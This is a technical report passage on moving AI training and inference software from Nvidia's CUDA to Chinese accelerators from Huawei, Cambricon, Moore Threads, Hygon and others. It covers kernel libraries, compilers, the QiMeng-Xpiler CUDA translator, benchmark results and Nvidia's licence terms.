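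Besides agreement between two kernels, DeepSeek required a token's result to stay identical wherever the token appears in a batch, so that training and inference compute exactly the same thing. This rules out a common way of speeding up attention, which splits one long sequence among several GPU cores and combines the partial sums. Without this splitting, some cores are idle in the last round of work.

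The blogger jianyuh explains the solution in reading notes on the V4 paper. One kernel handles the full rounds, running each sequence on a single core. A second kernel handles the incomplete last round by spreading each sequence over several cores, while keeping the first kernel's order of additions. The second kernel relies on a GPU feature that lets cores read each other's on-chip memory. It would probably need a different design on an Ascend 910, where cores exchange data through global memory.

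V4's training software also uses some graph tracing. jianyuh notes that DeepSeek traces the model's operators with TorchFX, a PyTorch tool, to find the smallest set of calculations it must repeat in the backward pass to save memory. China Telecom made a similar choice for Xing 4, deciding operator by operator which calculations to repeat.

### The fused expert kernel

DeepSeek tested one of its most demanding kernels on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The kernel runs an entire mixture-of-experts layer whose experts are spread across different chips. The layer sends each token to its experts, runs two steps of matrix multiplication and sends the results back. If these steps run one after another, the arithmetic units are idle during the transfers.

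DeepSeek's kernel divides the experts into small groups called waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and returns the results of the previous one. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the condition under which the arithmetic can hide all of the communication:

C ÷ B ≤ (operations per token and expert) ÷ (bytes sent per token and expert)

C is the chip's peak arithmetic speed and B is the bandwidth of its links to other chips. An expert has three h × d weight matrices, where h is the width of a token's vector and d is the width of the expert. At two operations per weight, each token needs 6hd operations. The chip sends h numbers of 8 bits to the expert and gets h numbers of 16 bits back, for a total of 3h bytes. The right-hand side is therefore 2d, which is 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro.

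A chip running at 800 TFLOP/s, the peak Tarasov and colleagues give for the 2024 Ascend 910, would need about 130 GB/s of bandwidth. A kernel that runs below the chip's peak needs less. If the chip had to send 16-bit numbers in both directions, the total would rise to 4h bytes and the required bandwidth to about 174 GB/s. Porting to a chip that lacks a suitable 8-bit format can therefore change how well the whole design works, even if every kernel is correct.

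The fused kernel ran 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than strong unfused versions on general inference workloads, and up to 1.96 times faster where delay matters most, such as generating answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gives a single range for tests on both platforms, so the gain on Ascend alone is unknown. Both figures are for inference workloads rather than full training steps, and neither compares the two chips. At that point, DeepSeek published only the CUDA version, under the name MegaMoE.

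The test does show that the wave schedule can work on both kinds of chip, though only the algorithm's design moved between them. In the same report, DeepSeek's advice to chip makers suggests replacing SwiGLU, V4's activation function, with one that needs no exponentials or divisions, because the activation can delay the matrix multiplications. This advice also suits Ascend chips, where the activation runs on the comparatively weak vector cores.

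### The release of September 30, 2026

Adapters that let TileLang compile for Ascend have been public since September 29, 2025, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*. The adapters' developers tested them on the 910 generation. TileLang's news log for Ascend lists a release of V4 kernels on April 24, 2026. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released a larger set of tools for the newer Ascend 950, with help from Huawei's engineers.

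TileLang gained native support for the 950. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* lists code generation, automatic scheduling and synchronisation among the new features. TechRadar still describes Ascend support as a separate repository, which matches how the older adapters were distributed, but ITHome's *DeepSeek 开源面向华为昇腾算力平台的基础设施组件，与英伟达平台一一对应* links to the main TileLang project for the new release.

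The release also included five libraries that correspond to ones DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia:

| Library | What it does | Form of the Ascend version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication | New repository, DeepGEMM-Ascend |
| DeepEP | Communication between chips, including sending tokens to experts | New repository, DeepEP-Ascend |
| TileKernels | Vector calculations and memory operations | Update to the existing project |
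| FlashMLA | Sparse attention | Update to the existing project |
| DeepSelect | Selecting data | Update to the existing project |

DeepGEMM-Ascend handles 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers. It has the same Python package name and form of interface as the Nvidia version, and DeepEP-Ascend's buffer interfaces also follow those of the original. Both libraries need an Ascend 950. According to TechRadar, DeepGEMM-Ascend also requires CANN 9.20, and DeepEP-Ascend requires a particular type of memory link between chips. Neither runs on the 910C, but an older port from the SGLang project, also called DeepEP-Ascend, does run on that generation.

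DeepSeek measured up to 99.8% of the theoretical peak for 16-bit matrix multiplication on the Ascend 950DT, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). This is a best case for one operator, because matrix multiplication runs almost entirely on the cube units, and with large matrices the chip reuses each number many times after loading it. TechRadar notes that the published benchmarks ran on a proof-of-concept kit that DeepSeek says is not available to the public. The result is good evidence that Ascend's software can get nearly full performance from the cube units, but weak evidence of the MFU of a training run, which also depends on attention, vector work, communication and recomputation.

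Even within the 950 generation, a kernel needs some flexibility. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that variants differ in number of cores, memory capacity and cache size. The variant tested had 28 cube cores and 56 vector cores. In a test of memory delays, the average time rose gradually from 134 to 182 nanoseconds as the number of program instances increased to 56, then jumped to 391 at 64, probably because the extra instances had to wait for a second round. A kernel with a fixed number of instances could slow down in the same way on a variant with fewer cores.

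### Familiar interfaces over new libraries

A training program passes tensors to DeepGEMM and gets a tensor back. DeepGEMM-Ascend accepts the same kind of call, so much of the surrounding Python code can stay the same, but the kernels have to change. According to the documentation in platoba's *DeepGEMM*, a copy of the project, the Nvidia library is "a single, cohesive CUDA codebase". Its kernels use Nvidia's matrix instructions and memories, while DeepGEMM-Ascend implements the same functions with its own instructions and data layouts.

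The portability here comes from an agreed set of functions rather than a compiler that translates GPU code. PyTorch and CANN already divide the work this way for standard operators, and DeepSeek's libraries extend the arrangement to the newer operators that large mixture-of-experts models need. DeepSeek and Huawei do the difficult work once, and other teams with the same chip can reuse it.

Other chip makers can implement the same functions. Moore Threads' *DeepGEMM Compatibility Wrapper (deep-gemm)* keeps DeepGEMM's import name and passes the calls to the company's own kernels. Its documentation lists the operations it currently covers, including several forms of matrix multiplication and the scoring step of sparse attention. Any other operation needs a new kernel before a program can call it.

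That need will recur with each new family of models. Gao, Pan and Su (2026) observe in *CANN Bench* that new families bring attention variants and expert-routing patterns that someone has to divide into tiles and schedule again for Ascend. A stable interface helps least with these operators because nobody has yet agreed on a function for them or implemented it.

TileLang is supposed to reduce the work of writing such new kernels. According to the announcement that ITHome summarises, every TileLang operator DeepSeek uses in training has a corresponding high-performance implementation on Ascend. That wording doesn't establish how much source code the two versions share. The headline claim in Leiphone's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* is that one set of code can run on every chip. This goes further than the evidence, and the same article explains that each target needs its own operations,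 hardware description, optimisation steps and code generator. A fair test would compile DeepSeek's unmodified GPU kernels for the Ascend 950 and compare their speed with that of the tuned Ascend versions.

Communication between chips is also difficult because Nvidia's library for it, NCCL, and Huawei's equivalent, HCCL, differ in their interfaces, speed and handling of faults. Leiphone warns that a small mistake in adapting one collective operation could ruin a training run without an error message. Keeping DeepEP's interface protects the model code from these differences, but engineers still have to test the new library at full scale.

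DeepSeek published the first substantial production figures for this software on December 1, 2026, and they concern inference. Its inference framework supports Nvidia and Huawei chips, as Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reported, and the Ascend version was already serving V4.1 Flash to large numbers of users. The median delay before the first token was 277 milliseconds on the Ascend 950DT and 205 on an unnamed rival chip. At the same prices, an Ascend chip earned about 37% as much per hour as the rival. Without the rival's name, nobody can work out how much of that difference comes from hardware rather than software.

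## Cambricon's Neuware: graph compiler, kernel language and code translation

DeepSeek and Huawei moved DeepSeek's libraries to Ascend by writing new kernels and keeping the functions that call them the same. Cambricon, a Beijing company whose accelerators are called MLUs, needs similar work for its own chips. Its software platform, Neuware, has much the same layers as Huawei's CANN. Researchers with close ties to the company have tried to avoid rewriting CUDA kernels by translating them automatically.

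### The layers of Neuware

When Cambricon was selling its early MLU100 card, Neuware consisted mainly of a runtime, CNRT, and a library of machine-learning operations, CNML. Cambricon proposed connecting both to MXNet, a framework that its developers have since retired. CNNL later replaced CNML as the main operator library.

PyTorch now runs on Cambricon's chips through a plug-in called torch_mlu, the counterpart of torch_npu on Ascend. In eager mode, each standard operator calls a ready-made kernel, usually from CNNL. Cambricon's annual report for 2025, *中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026), also lists TensorFlow and the Chinese framework Paddle as supported for training and inference. Cambricon argues that this reduces the work of moving existing code. That is plausible for a model built from standard operators, but a custom CUDA kernel still needs a new version.

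Cambricon's graph compiler, MagicMind, is an inference engine built on MLIR and introduced in 2021. It imports a trained model, optimises its graph and produces a program for the chip, much as Huawei's atc tool and Graph Engine do offline.

Cambricon's training software also does some graph compilation. In the first half of 2025, it could fuse parts of a PyTorch graph and generate operators automatically. But the annual report discusses graph optimisation under inference, and its account of training software is mostly about framework compatibility, communication between chips and tools for finding faults. Graph compilers probably matter more for inference than for training on Cambricon's chips, as they do on Ascend.

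### The same addition in CUDA and BANG C

Engineers write new MLU kernels in BANG C, which extends a subset of C and C++. Each core has two local memories, NRAM for data such as activations and WRAM for weights, and a kernel must copy data into them before it can compute. The chip has instructions for whole operations, including convolution, pooling and matrix multiplication, and variable-length vector instructions.

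A CUDA kernel that adds two arrays of 16-bit numbers can be very short:

```
__global__ void add(half* c, half* a, half* b, int n) {
  int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
  if (i < n) c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

The BANG C version below follows the pattern of an example in slides by Cambricon (2022):

```
__mlu_entry__ void add(half* c, half* a, half* b) {
  __nram__ half x[N];
  __nram__ half y[N];
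  int start = taskId * N;
  __memcpy(x, a + start, N * sizeof(half), GDRAM2NRAM);
  __memcpy(y, b + start, N * sizeof(half), GDRAM2NRAM);
  __bang_add(x, x, y, N);
  __memcpy(c + start, x, N * sizeof(half), NRAM2GDRAM);
}
```

Each CUDA thread adds one pair of numbers, and the GPU moves the data through its caches and registers. Each BANG C task copies in two blocks of N numbers, adds them with one instruction and copies the result out. If the arrays have 2,309 numbers and N is 256, nine tasks handle the first 2,304 and a tenth handles the last five. The CUDA kernel's "if" statement handles the remainder. The BANG C kernel as written would read past the end of the arrays, so the programmer has to shorten the last copies and the last addition.

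Cambricon's own example uses a different instruction, `__bang_cycle_add`, which adds a short array repeatedly along a longer one. It can add a bias of 512 numbers to each of eight rows at once. A CUDA programmer might write the same thing as `b[i] + a[i % 512]`, so anyone translating the kernel has to recognise that the remainder operation repeats the array `a`.

A kernel that copies and computes one after the other, like the simple TileLang kernel for Ascend, leaves the arithmetic units idle during transfers. Cambricon's compiler, CNCC, can reduce this idle time by overlapping the steps through automatic software pipelining, according to a lab manual from the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing. CNCC also assigns registers and reorders instructions. It puts a program's stack in NRAM by default, so local variables take up space that data could use unless the programmer changes a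 setting. In one of the manual's exercises, students write an operator called PowerDifference, which takes a line or two of ordinary Python, and add it to a library and to TensorFlow. The exercise is estimated to take about 150 lines of code and 10 hours.

Matrix multiplication requires one input to be in NRAM and the other in WRAM. The result goes back to NRAM, where vector instructions can apply an activation to it directly. On recent Ascend 910 chips, the result has to pass through global memory first. A fused kernel designed for one Chinese accelerator may therefore need a different structure on another.

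### Triton-Linalg

Cambricon has also published Triton-Linalg, which, like Huawei's Triton-Ascend, translates Triton kernels into MLIR's Linalg dialect. According to the project's main page, *triton-linalg*, the tool converts a Triton matrix multiplication to linalg.matmul, a reduction to linalg.reduce and element-wise arithmetic to linalg.map.

The translator tries to identify the purpose of an operation early. For instance, it can turn a reduction into a pooling operation, which should suit a chip with a pooling instruction.

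Memory access is again the difficult part. The blogger tfruan2000 explains in *triton-linalg* that the translator checks whether the addresses in a kernel are contiguous. It produces a single copy if they are, or a "gather" operation that collects the numbers individually if they are scattered. If the analysis can't find a regular pattern, the translator treats the memory as a region of unlimited size. Microsoft's similar project, triton-shared, instead works out a definite shape and the distance between rows at the start.

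A copy maps well to BANG C's __memcpy, but scattered access is likely to be slower. The same Triton source could therefore run on both an Nvidia GPU and an MLU but lose much of its speed on the MLU, as some kernels do on Ascend.

The public code handles only part of the compilation for a chip. RISC-V International, the organisation behind the RISC-V instruction set, notes that only the Triton front end of Triton-Linalg is complete and that a back end for ordinary CPUs is still in development. Outside developers can study how Cambricon interprets a Triton kernel, but they need the company's other software to run it on an MLU.

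### Translating CUDA with QiMeng-Xpiler

A team with many CUDA kernels may prefer to translate them instead of rewriting them in Triton. *QiMeng-Xpiler* (Dong, Wen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the systems conference OSDI, describes a program that translates kernels between CUDA C, BANG C, AMD's HIP and C with Intel's VNNI instructions. Dong, Wen and their colleagues work at Chinese research institutions and at Cambricon, whose chairman, Chen Tianshi, is a co-author.

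QiMeng-Xpiler combines a language model, GPT-4, with an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. GPT-4 is good at the overall structure of a program but often gets numbers wrong. In one direct translation from CUDA to BANG C, it gave a vector instruction a length of 1,024 instead of the correct 2,309. A solver can find such a number quickly but cannot design a whole kernel in a reasonable time.

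The program therefore translates code in small steps, of which there are 11 kinds. Seven change loops, for example by turning CUDA's threads into an ordinary loop or splitting one loop into two. Two deal with memory, and the last two replace loops with special instructions or do the reverse. For the addition above, the program could first rewrite the CUDA kernel as a loop over 2,309 numbers. It could then split the loop into blocks, insert the copies to and from NRAM, and replace the inner loop with __bang_add.

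Before each step, GPT-4 labels the calculations in the source code, and a search engine finds the relevant passages in the target chip's programming manual. GPT-4 then writes the new version using those passages and examples. QiMeng-Xpiler runs unit tests on the result and, if one fails, compares intermediate values with those of the earlier version to locate the error. The solver then looks for loop limits, array positions or instruction lengths that make the two versions match. With blocks of 256, for example, block number i and position j must satisfy 256i + j < 2,309, which limits the tenth block to five numbers.

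Different orders of steps can produce a correct kernel, so QiMeng-Xpiler also searches for a fast one. It tries every available block size and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose the order of the steps. Each search runs 512 simulations of up to 13 steps. BANG C's large instructions leave few choices of block size. Multiplying two 512 × 512 matrices has 10 options on the MLU, compared with 150 on the GPU.

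Dong and colleagues tested 21 operators with eight shapes each, 168 cases in all, ranging from 7 to 214 lines of code. The results from CUDA C to BANG C show how much each part of the method contributes:

| Method | Programs that compiled | Programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 50.6% | 7.7% |
| OpenAI o1 with examples | 51.8% | 48.2% |
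| QiMeng-Xpiler without the solver | 82.7% | 54.2% |
| The same, with GPT-4 debugging its own code | 87.5% | 54.8% |
| QiMeng-Xpiler | 100% | 91.7% |

Working in small steps with passages from the manual raised GPT-4's pass rate by 46.5 percentage points, and the solver added another 37.5. Asking the model to find its own mistakes helped more programs compile but hardly improved the results. Both language models are old, and newer ones would probably do much better than these did without the solver. Claude Code, for example, wrote correct Triton kernels for most of the operators in *KernelGenBench* on every platform.

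Success also depended on how similar the two languages were. All the translations from CUDA to HIP passed, since AMD designed HIP to resemble CUDA. The pass rate was 86.9% from HIP to BANG C and 95.8% from BANG C to CUDA.

These percentages depend on the unit tests. Dong and colleagues describe the solver as a way to guarantee correctness, but QiMeng-Xpiler calls it only after a test has failed, so a translation that is wrong for an untested input can still pass the tests. For training, engineers would also need to compare gradients and loss curves, as China Telecom's engineers did when they moved models to MindSpore.

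On average, the translated programs ran at 0.78 times the speed of PyTorch with the manufacturers' own libraries, and in the best case they ran twice as fast. The average covers translation from CUDA to BANG C, HIP and VNNI, and from VNNI to CUDA, so it doesn't measure performance on Cambricon's chip alone. A kernel that runs at 78% of a library's speed is useful for operations the library lacks, but replacing CNNL's matrix multiplication with such a kernel would slow training.

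Translation is also slow compared with ordinary compilation. Six typical operators took 1.2 to 7.8 hours each to translate from CUDA to BANG C, with an average of 3.7 hours. Most training programs would need each translation only once, and it is still faster than writing a difficult kernel by hand.

The hardest operator was deformable attention, which reads an image at positions that the model chooses. Its code checks whether each position is inside the image and fills 512 values with zeros if it isn't. GPT-4 could not convert these nested loops and conditions into vector instructions, and the solver could not extract conditions from them to repair the code. Human programmers had to finish the translation for the MLU:

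| Programmer | By hand | With QiMeng-Xpiler | Speed by hand | Speed with QiMeng-Xpiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | About 6 days | 4.5 hours, plus 0.5 hours of debugging | 100% | 69.2% |
| Junior | About 30 days | 4.5 hours, plus 3 hours of debugging | 49.9% | 65.2% |

The speeds are relative to the senior programmer's handwritten kernel. With QiMeng-Xpiler, the junior programmer produced a faster kernel, but the senior programmer's kernel lost almost a third of its speed.

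Dong and colleagues report that the tool improved productivity by up to 96 times, a figure that comes from dividing 30 days of 24 hours by 7.5 hours. With eight-hour working days, the improvement would be 32 times for the junior programmer and just under 10 times for the senior one. The corrected ratios are still rough because the experiment involved only two students and two engineers.

QiMeng-Xpiler shows that a tool can translate many individual CUDA kernels for a very different chip. Its test set includes matrix multiplication, normalisation and self-attention, which matter in transformers. But it does not list separate tests for backward versions of these operators, an optimiser step or communication between chips. A complete training program also needs these parts, and they have to work together on thousands of chips.

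### Training in Cambricon's filings

Cambricon has described training as a priority since at least 2025, when it wrote in its report for the first half of the year, *中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司2025年半年度报告*, that it was working hard to support and optimise pre-training and reinforcement learning for large models. In the same report, it acknowledged that Nvidia still had an absolute advantage in AI chips worldwide.

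Cambricon also extended its support for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Fortune (2025), and announced a 4 billion yuan share sale to fund a chip platform for large models. The sale raised 3.985 billion yuan in October 2025, partly for software. Supporting a model means that Cambricon has adapted its software to the model, which is weaker evidence of training moving off Nvidia than a customer training such a model from scratch on Cambricon chips.

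According to its annual report, Cambricon improved the communication that sends tokens to experts on different chips during 2025, and added new algorithms to its library for collective communication. It also upgraded tools that search large logs for faults, find uneven performance across a cluster and check numerical accuracy in reinforcement learning. The company reports that it trained several types of model and checked the results, finding a significant gain in speed and no loss of accuracy. It does not name the models or give the number of chips, the length of the runs or the baseline for the speed gain.

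Cambricon spent about 357 million yuan on software in 2025, or 31% of the 1,166 million it spent on its research projects. It worked with several internet companies to adapt operators, frameworks and communication, and its five largest customers accounted for 88.66% of revenue. A few large buyers can probably get direct help from its engineers, as China Telecom did from Huawei, while a smaller team would depend more on the standard version of Neuware.

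Cambricon's revenue rose more than fivefold in 2025, to 6.5 billion yuan, but the company does not report sales for training and inference separately. Internet Info Agency's *Cambricon H1 2026 Revenue Hits RMB 5.996 Billion, Up 108% YoY* (2026) reports revenue of almost 6 billion yuan for the first half of 2026 and says the company was expanding the use of its large-scale training technologies, but it contains no figures for training. In October 2026, Zaobao described Cambricon's work for DeepSeek and Moonshot as support for running their models, which suggests inference rather than training.

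Neither Cambricon nor any named customer appears to have published an MFU for training on Cambricon's chips. China Telecom gives none for Xing 4 either, but its measurements of training steps allow a rough estimate. Cambricon's filings contain no comparable measurements. An estimate would also need each chip's peak speed, and the annual report lists no cloud chip newer than the Siyuan 370, from 2021.

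## CUDA-like toolkits and FlagOS: one program for several Chinese chips

Moving a CUDA kernel to Ascend or Cambricon chips means restructuring it, because those chips do not run thousands of small threads the way a GPU does. Several other Chinese companies, including Moore Threads, Hygon, MetaX and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, sell accelerators that do, so they can offer toolkits that accept CUDA source code with few changes. That compatibility matters commercially because CUDA has roughly five million developers, according to Jiemian News' *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance*. Developers of FlagOS, a project led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), instead write operators in Triton and rely on a separate compiler back end for each chip.

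### Reusing CUDA source code

Moore Threads' platform, MUSA, copies CUDA's language and many of its function names. For example, CUDA's function for reserving memory, cudaMalloc, becomes musaMalloc. The CUDA addition kernel that had to be rewritten in Cambricon's BANG C could stay unchanged in MUSA, including the line that calculates each thread's position.

A tool called Musify does the renaming. According to Moore Threads' *Musify工具的安装和使用*, it replaces CUDA names in the source files with their MUSA equivalents and can also convert MUSA code back to CUDA. Musify only edits text, so a successful conversion does not mean that the chip supports everything the program uses.

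AMD has similar tools for converting CUDA code to HIP, its own CUDA-like language. AMD's *HIP porting guide* describes hipify-perl, which matches patterns in the text, and hipify-clang, which parses the whole program. hipify-clang is more powerful, but it needs a CUDA installation and source code that already compiles. Both tools are relevant to Hygon because its toolkit, DTK, closely follows AMD's software. A guide from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), which uses an old version of DTK (22.10.1), shows how to compile programs for Hygon's accelerators with AMD's hipcc, giving an AMD chip design, gfx906, as the target.

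Developers can also leave the source files unchanged. Moore Threads' compiler, mcc, accepts CUDA files directly and has a mode in which a separate library redirects CUDA calls to MUSA. The *MCC User Manual* lists CUDA 11.4 as the compatible version, though the manual may be out of date. T-Head's compiler, ppu-clang, supports versions up to CUDA 12.9, according to Alibaba Cloud's *编译器使用指南*. It comes with a wrapper that translates commands for Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, into its own, so build scripts can stay the same too, although about 30 nvcc options do not work. MetaX has a comparable platform called MACA.

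People who only write PyTorch models see little of this. With Moore Threads' *torch_musa*, they change the device name from "cuda" to "musa". On Hygon's accelerators, they may not need to change the device name at all. Jishuzhan's *曙光超算互联网平台SCNet之国产异构加速卡DCU* shows a session in which PyTorch's check for a CUDA device returned "True" on a Hygon card.

In all these cases, a compiler builds a new program for the chip from source code. Ye's *feat: Support Moore Threads GPU* does this for llama.cpp, an inference program, by compiling its CUDA files with mcc. The change also records that MUSA had added support for `__vsubss4`, a CUDA function that subtracts four small integers at once. Code that calls such a function won't compile until the toolkit has an equivalent.

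### Inline assembly and thread groups

CUDA programmers sometimes insert instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language, to control the hardware more closely. A compiler for another chip has to find an equivalent for each instruction. T-Head supports most of PTX up to version 8.8, but the gaps in its support for CUDA and PTX have different effects:

| Feature in the CUDA code | Result with T-Head's compiler |
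|---|---|
| Cache hints attached to loads and stores | The program runs, but the chip ignores the hints |
| Instructions that set a cache eviction policy | Compilation fails |
| Kernels that launch other kernels | The program reports an error when it runs |
| Some instructions added after PTX 7.6 | The program compiles, then reports an error when it runs |
| Matrix instructions (mma) | Dense matrices work in five number formats |

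Errors that appear only at run time are the most awkward, because a large program can look fully ported until it runs the affected kernel. The five matrix formats are two kinds of 8-bit integer, FP16, BF16 and TF32. They do not include 8-bit floating point, so a training kernel that uses PTX for that format needs another implementation. The compiler also does not produce PTX. Standard Triton generates PTX when compiling for Nvidia chips, so it needs a different back end for T-Head's chips.

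The width of a thread group causes less obvious problems. An Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members can exchange data directly. The AMD design in the USTC guide uses groups of 64, and Moore Threads' S4000 uses groups of 128. Suppose a kernel sums 256 numbers, one per thread, by adding the numbers within each group and then combining these partial sums. If it reads a group width of 64 from the chip, it combines four partial sums. But if its addition loop was written for 32 threads, each partial sum covers only half its group, and the total leaves out 128 numbers.

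SCALE's *Inline PTX support* describes the same weakness in PTX code. SCALE compiles CUDA programs for other makers' GPUs and warns programmers about instructions that depend on the width. The llama.cpp developers chose a simpler solution in *musa*, a change by yeahdongcn (2025) that makes the program treat every MUSA device as if its groups had 32 threads. The change's original title mentioned only one matrix-multiplication kernel, but the final version applies to the whole device.

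### A matrix multiplication on the S4000

Treating a wide group as a narrow one can keep the results correct and still waste most of the chip. Moore Threads' *MTT S4000 GEMM 优化全实现* (2026), a post on the company's blog, follows a programmer who tuned a 16-bit matrix multiplication:

| Version of the kernel | Speed (GFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| First version | 3,640 |
| Loads the next tiles during the multiplication | 10,683 |
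| Uses 32×32×16 tiles instead of 16×16×16 | 26,274 |
| Simpler address calculations and wider loads | 35,956 |
| Larger blocks, with half as many barriers | 42,634 |
| Still wider loads | 44,859 |
| Asynchronous copies that bypass the registers | 48,700 |
| Reuses a transposed copy of the second matrix | 53,065 |
| Final version | 53,573 |
| Moore Threads' own library, muBLAS | 86,013 |

The early versions used a tile size common in CUDA programs, which occupies only 32 of the 128 threads in each group and leaves the rest idle. The programmer then found a matrix instruction in MUSA's header files that handles larger tiles and uses all 128 threads. It performs 32,768 operations at a time instead of 8,192, and switching to it made the kernel about 2.5 times faster. The original code was correct, so neither a renaming tool nor a test of the results would have revealed the problem.

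One of the later optimisations would be unsafe in training. The kernel reuses the transposed matrix whenever the original's address and dimensions are unchanged, without checking its contents. The benchmark always used the same inputs, but during training the optimiser normally updates the weights in place, so the kernel would keep multiplying by old weights without reporting an error. Before this optimisation, the kernel reached 50,672 GFLOPS, or 59% of muBLAS's speed.

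Newer chips may widen the gap between compatible code and fast code. Moore Threads' tuning guide, *性能瓶颈分析*, still gives a CUDA-style example with 16×16×16 tiles, but refers developers to separate interfaces for matrix arithmetic and data movement on the company's MP31 chips. In *MTT S5000*, the company advertises "near-zero-effort code migration" for its current accelerator. That may be true of ordinary PyTorch models, but a team with its own matrix kernels will probably have to rewrite some of them.

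### Closed libraries

A CUDA program can also depend on libraries that Nvidia distributes only in compiled form, such as cuBLAS and cuDNN. A team cannot recompile these for another chip, so the chip maker has to write replacements. Moore Threads has muBLAS and muDNN, plus MCCL for communication between chips. Thrust, a CUDA library of parallel algorithms, is open source, so Moore Threads could adapt it. The company's *Alinux MUSA SDK install guide* lists its version of Thrust.

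A CUDA-like toolkit has to match CUDA's results as well as its function names. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* for version 1.5.3 of T-Head's software list several faults that earlier checks had missed. A normalisation operator could return "not a number", an 8-bit matrix multiplication lost accuracy when the program added a bias, and a kernel that sends tokens between machines could hang at random. Such a hang could stop a training run even if the team's own code had no faults.

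Hygon's customers have ported some large programs. *软硬协同* (Yang Chao, 2025), slides from a talk by a Hygon employee, describes help with porting physics programs, including QUDA, originally a CUDA library. The work covered more than 200,000 lines of code, and one algorithm ran on 1,024 Hygon accelerators. For another program, which simulates a particle accelerator, the developers rewrote algorithms to suit the libraries Hygon supports.

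The slides also compare an image-reconstruction program running on Hygon's accelerator and on Nvidia's A100. The port kept the Hygon chip more than 90% busy, but training ran at 12 iterations per second, two-thirds of the A100's speed. The A100 reached 18 iterations per second while 60% busy.

### Nvidia's licence

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA 13.3, forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of Nvidia's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The clause has been in the licence installed with CUDA since version 11.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*. The article suggests that the clause was aimed at projects such as ZLUDA, which runs CUDA programs on other makers' GPUs, and perhaps at some Chinese GPU makers.

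The clause covers programs that Nvidia's tools have already compiled. A team can rename functions in its own source code and compile it with mcc without reverse-engineering such a program, so the clause does not appear to prohibit the main method behind MUSA and DTK. Under the licence, developers also keep the rights to their own applications.

Another term in Nvidia's licence could still cause difficulties, because it allows the toolkit to be used to develop applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". Someone who installs CUDA just to run hipify-clang for a Hygon chip might breach this term. Musify and hipify-perl don't require CUDA to be installed. Nvidia can end the licence if a user doesn't fix a breach within 30 days of being notified.

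### FlagGems and FlagTree

Moore Threads supports Triton as well as CUDA-style code. When it adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to the S5000, it offered developers both MUSA C and a Triton toolchain, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads completes full adaptation of Qwen3.5 model* (2026). FlagOS extends the Triton approach to chips from many makers, including chips that do not resemble GPUs.

FlagGems, FlagOS's operator library, adds its own Triton kernels to those PyTorch looks up in eager mode, as PyTorch explained when the library joined its ecosystem. A call to softmax, for example, then runs a FlagGems kernel that the Triton compiler has built for the chip in use. According to FlagOS's *Running FlagGems on Non-NVIDIA Hardware*, once developers have switched the library on, they can move to another chip without changing the model's code.

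*Adding Triton Backend for Aten operators*, a proposal on PyTorch's developer forum, explains the reasoning behind this design. The proposal is to keep PyTorch's full operators, write each one once in Triton and leave the differences between chips to the compilers. Other methods break the operators down into a smaller set so that each chip maker has fewer to implement. The Triton approach works in eager mode, which many training programs use, but on its own it does not optimise a whole graph or fuse arbitrary adjacent operators in a model.

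The library has more than 180 operators according to PyTorch, and more than 200 according to FlagOS, which also lists support for 12 chip vendors. PyTorch itself has many more operators, so a program that needs one missing from the library still depends on the chip maker's own kernel.

FlagTree is the compiler project. It collects Triton back ends for different chips in one repository, but they do not all use the same version of Triton. The table combines information from FlagTree's project page in September 2026 with an undated support list on FlagGems' project page:

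| Chip maker | Triton version in FlagTree | Latest version change or addition | FlagGems support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 3.6 | May 2026 | Yes |
| Moore Threads | 3.6 | May 2026 | Yes |
| MetaX | 3.6 | June 2026 | Yes |
| T-Head | 3.6 | August 2026 | Not listed |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 3.5 | June 2026 | Partial |
| Cambricon | 3.2 | July 2025 | Yes |

The versions were further behind a year earlier. Moore Threads' back end, for instance, started on Triton 3.1 in March 2025 and moved to 3.2 and then 3.6 within three weeks in spring 2026. The remaining differences limit portability, because a kernel that uses a feature added after Triton 3.2 will not compile for Cambricon's chips.

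### What each vendor still has to write

The chips can share the Triton language, the source code of many operators and part of the compiler. Each vendor still needs a runtime, a compatible version of PyTorch and a back end that turns Triton's IR into instructions for its hardware. According to FlagOS's guide, vendors typically maintain their own builds of PyTorch and Triton. FlagGems can also include a Triton version of an operator written for a particular chip. In those cases, the chips share the function that the model calls but not the operator's code, as with DeepSeek's libraries for Nvidia and Ascend.

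Sharing code between back ends can also cause conflicts. Kafka-Hatsune's *Fea/warp layout broadcast from upstream triton*, a recent change to FlagTree, adds an improvement from standard Triton that lets threads in a group exchange certain data directly instead of through shared memory, which also avoids a barrier. MetaX's back end combines some of the AMD code with its own older version of a related file, and the new code would not compile with that file. So the developers kept the old method for MetaX and enabled the improvement only in the Nvidia and AMD configuration.

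The change passed all 88 new test cases on an Nvidia H20, but the AMD version was only compiled, not run. The full MetaX build and hardware tests were left to a separate automated system. A project with this many back ends needs regular access to every chip, since a change that helps one can break another.

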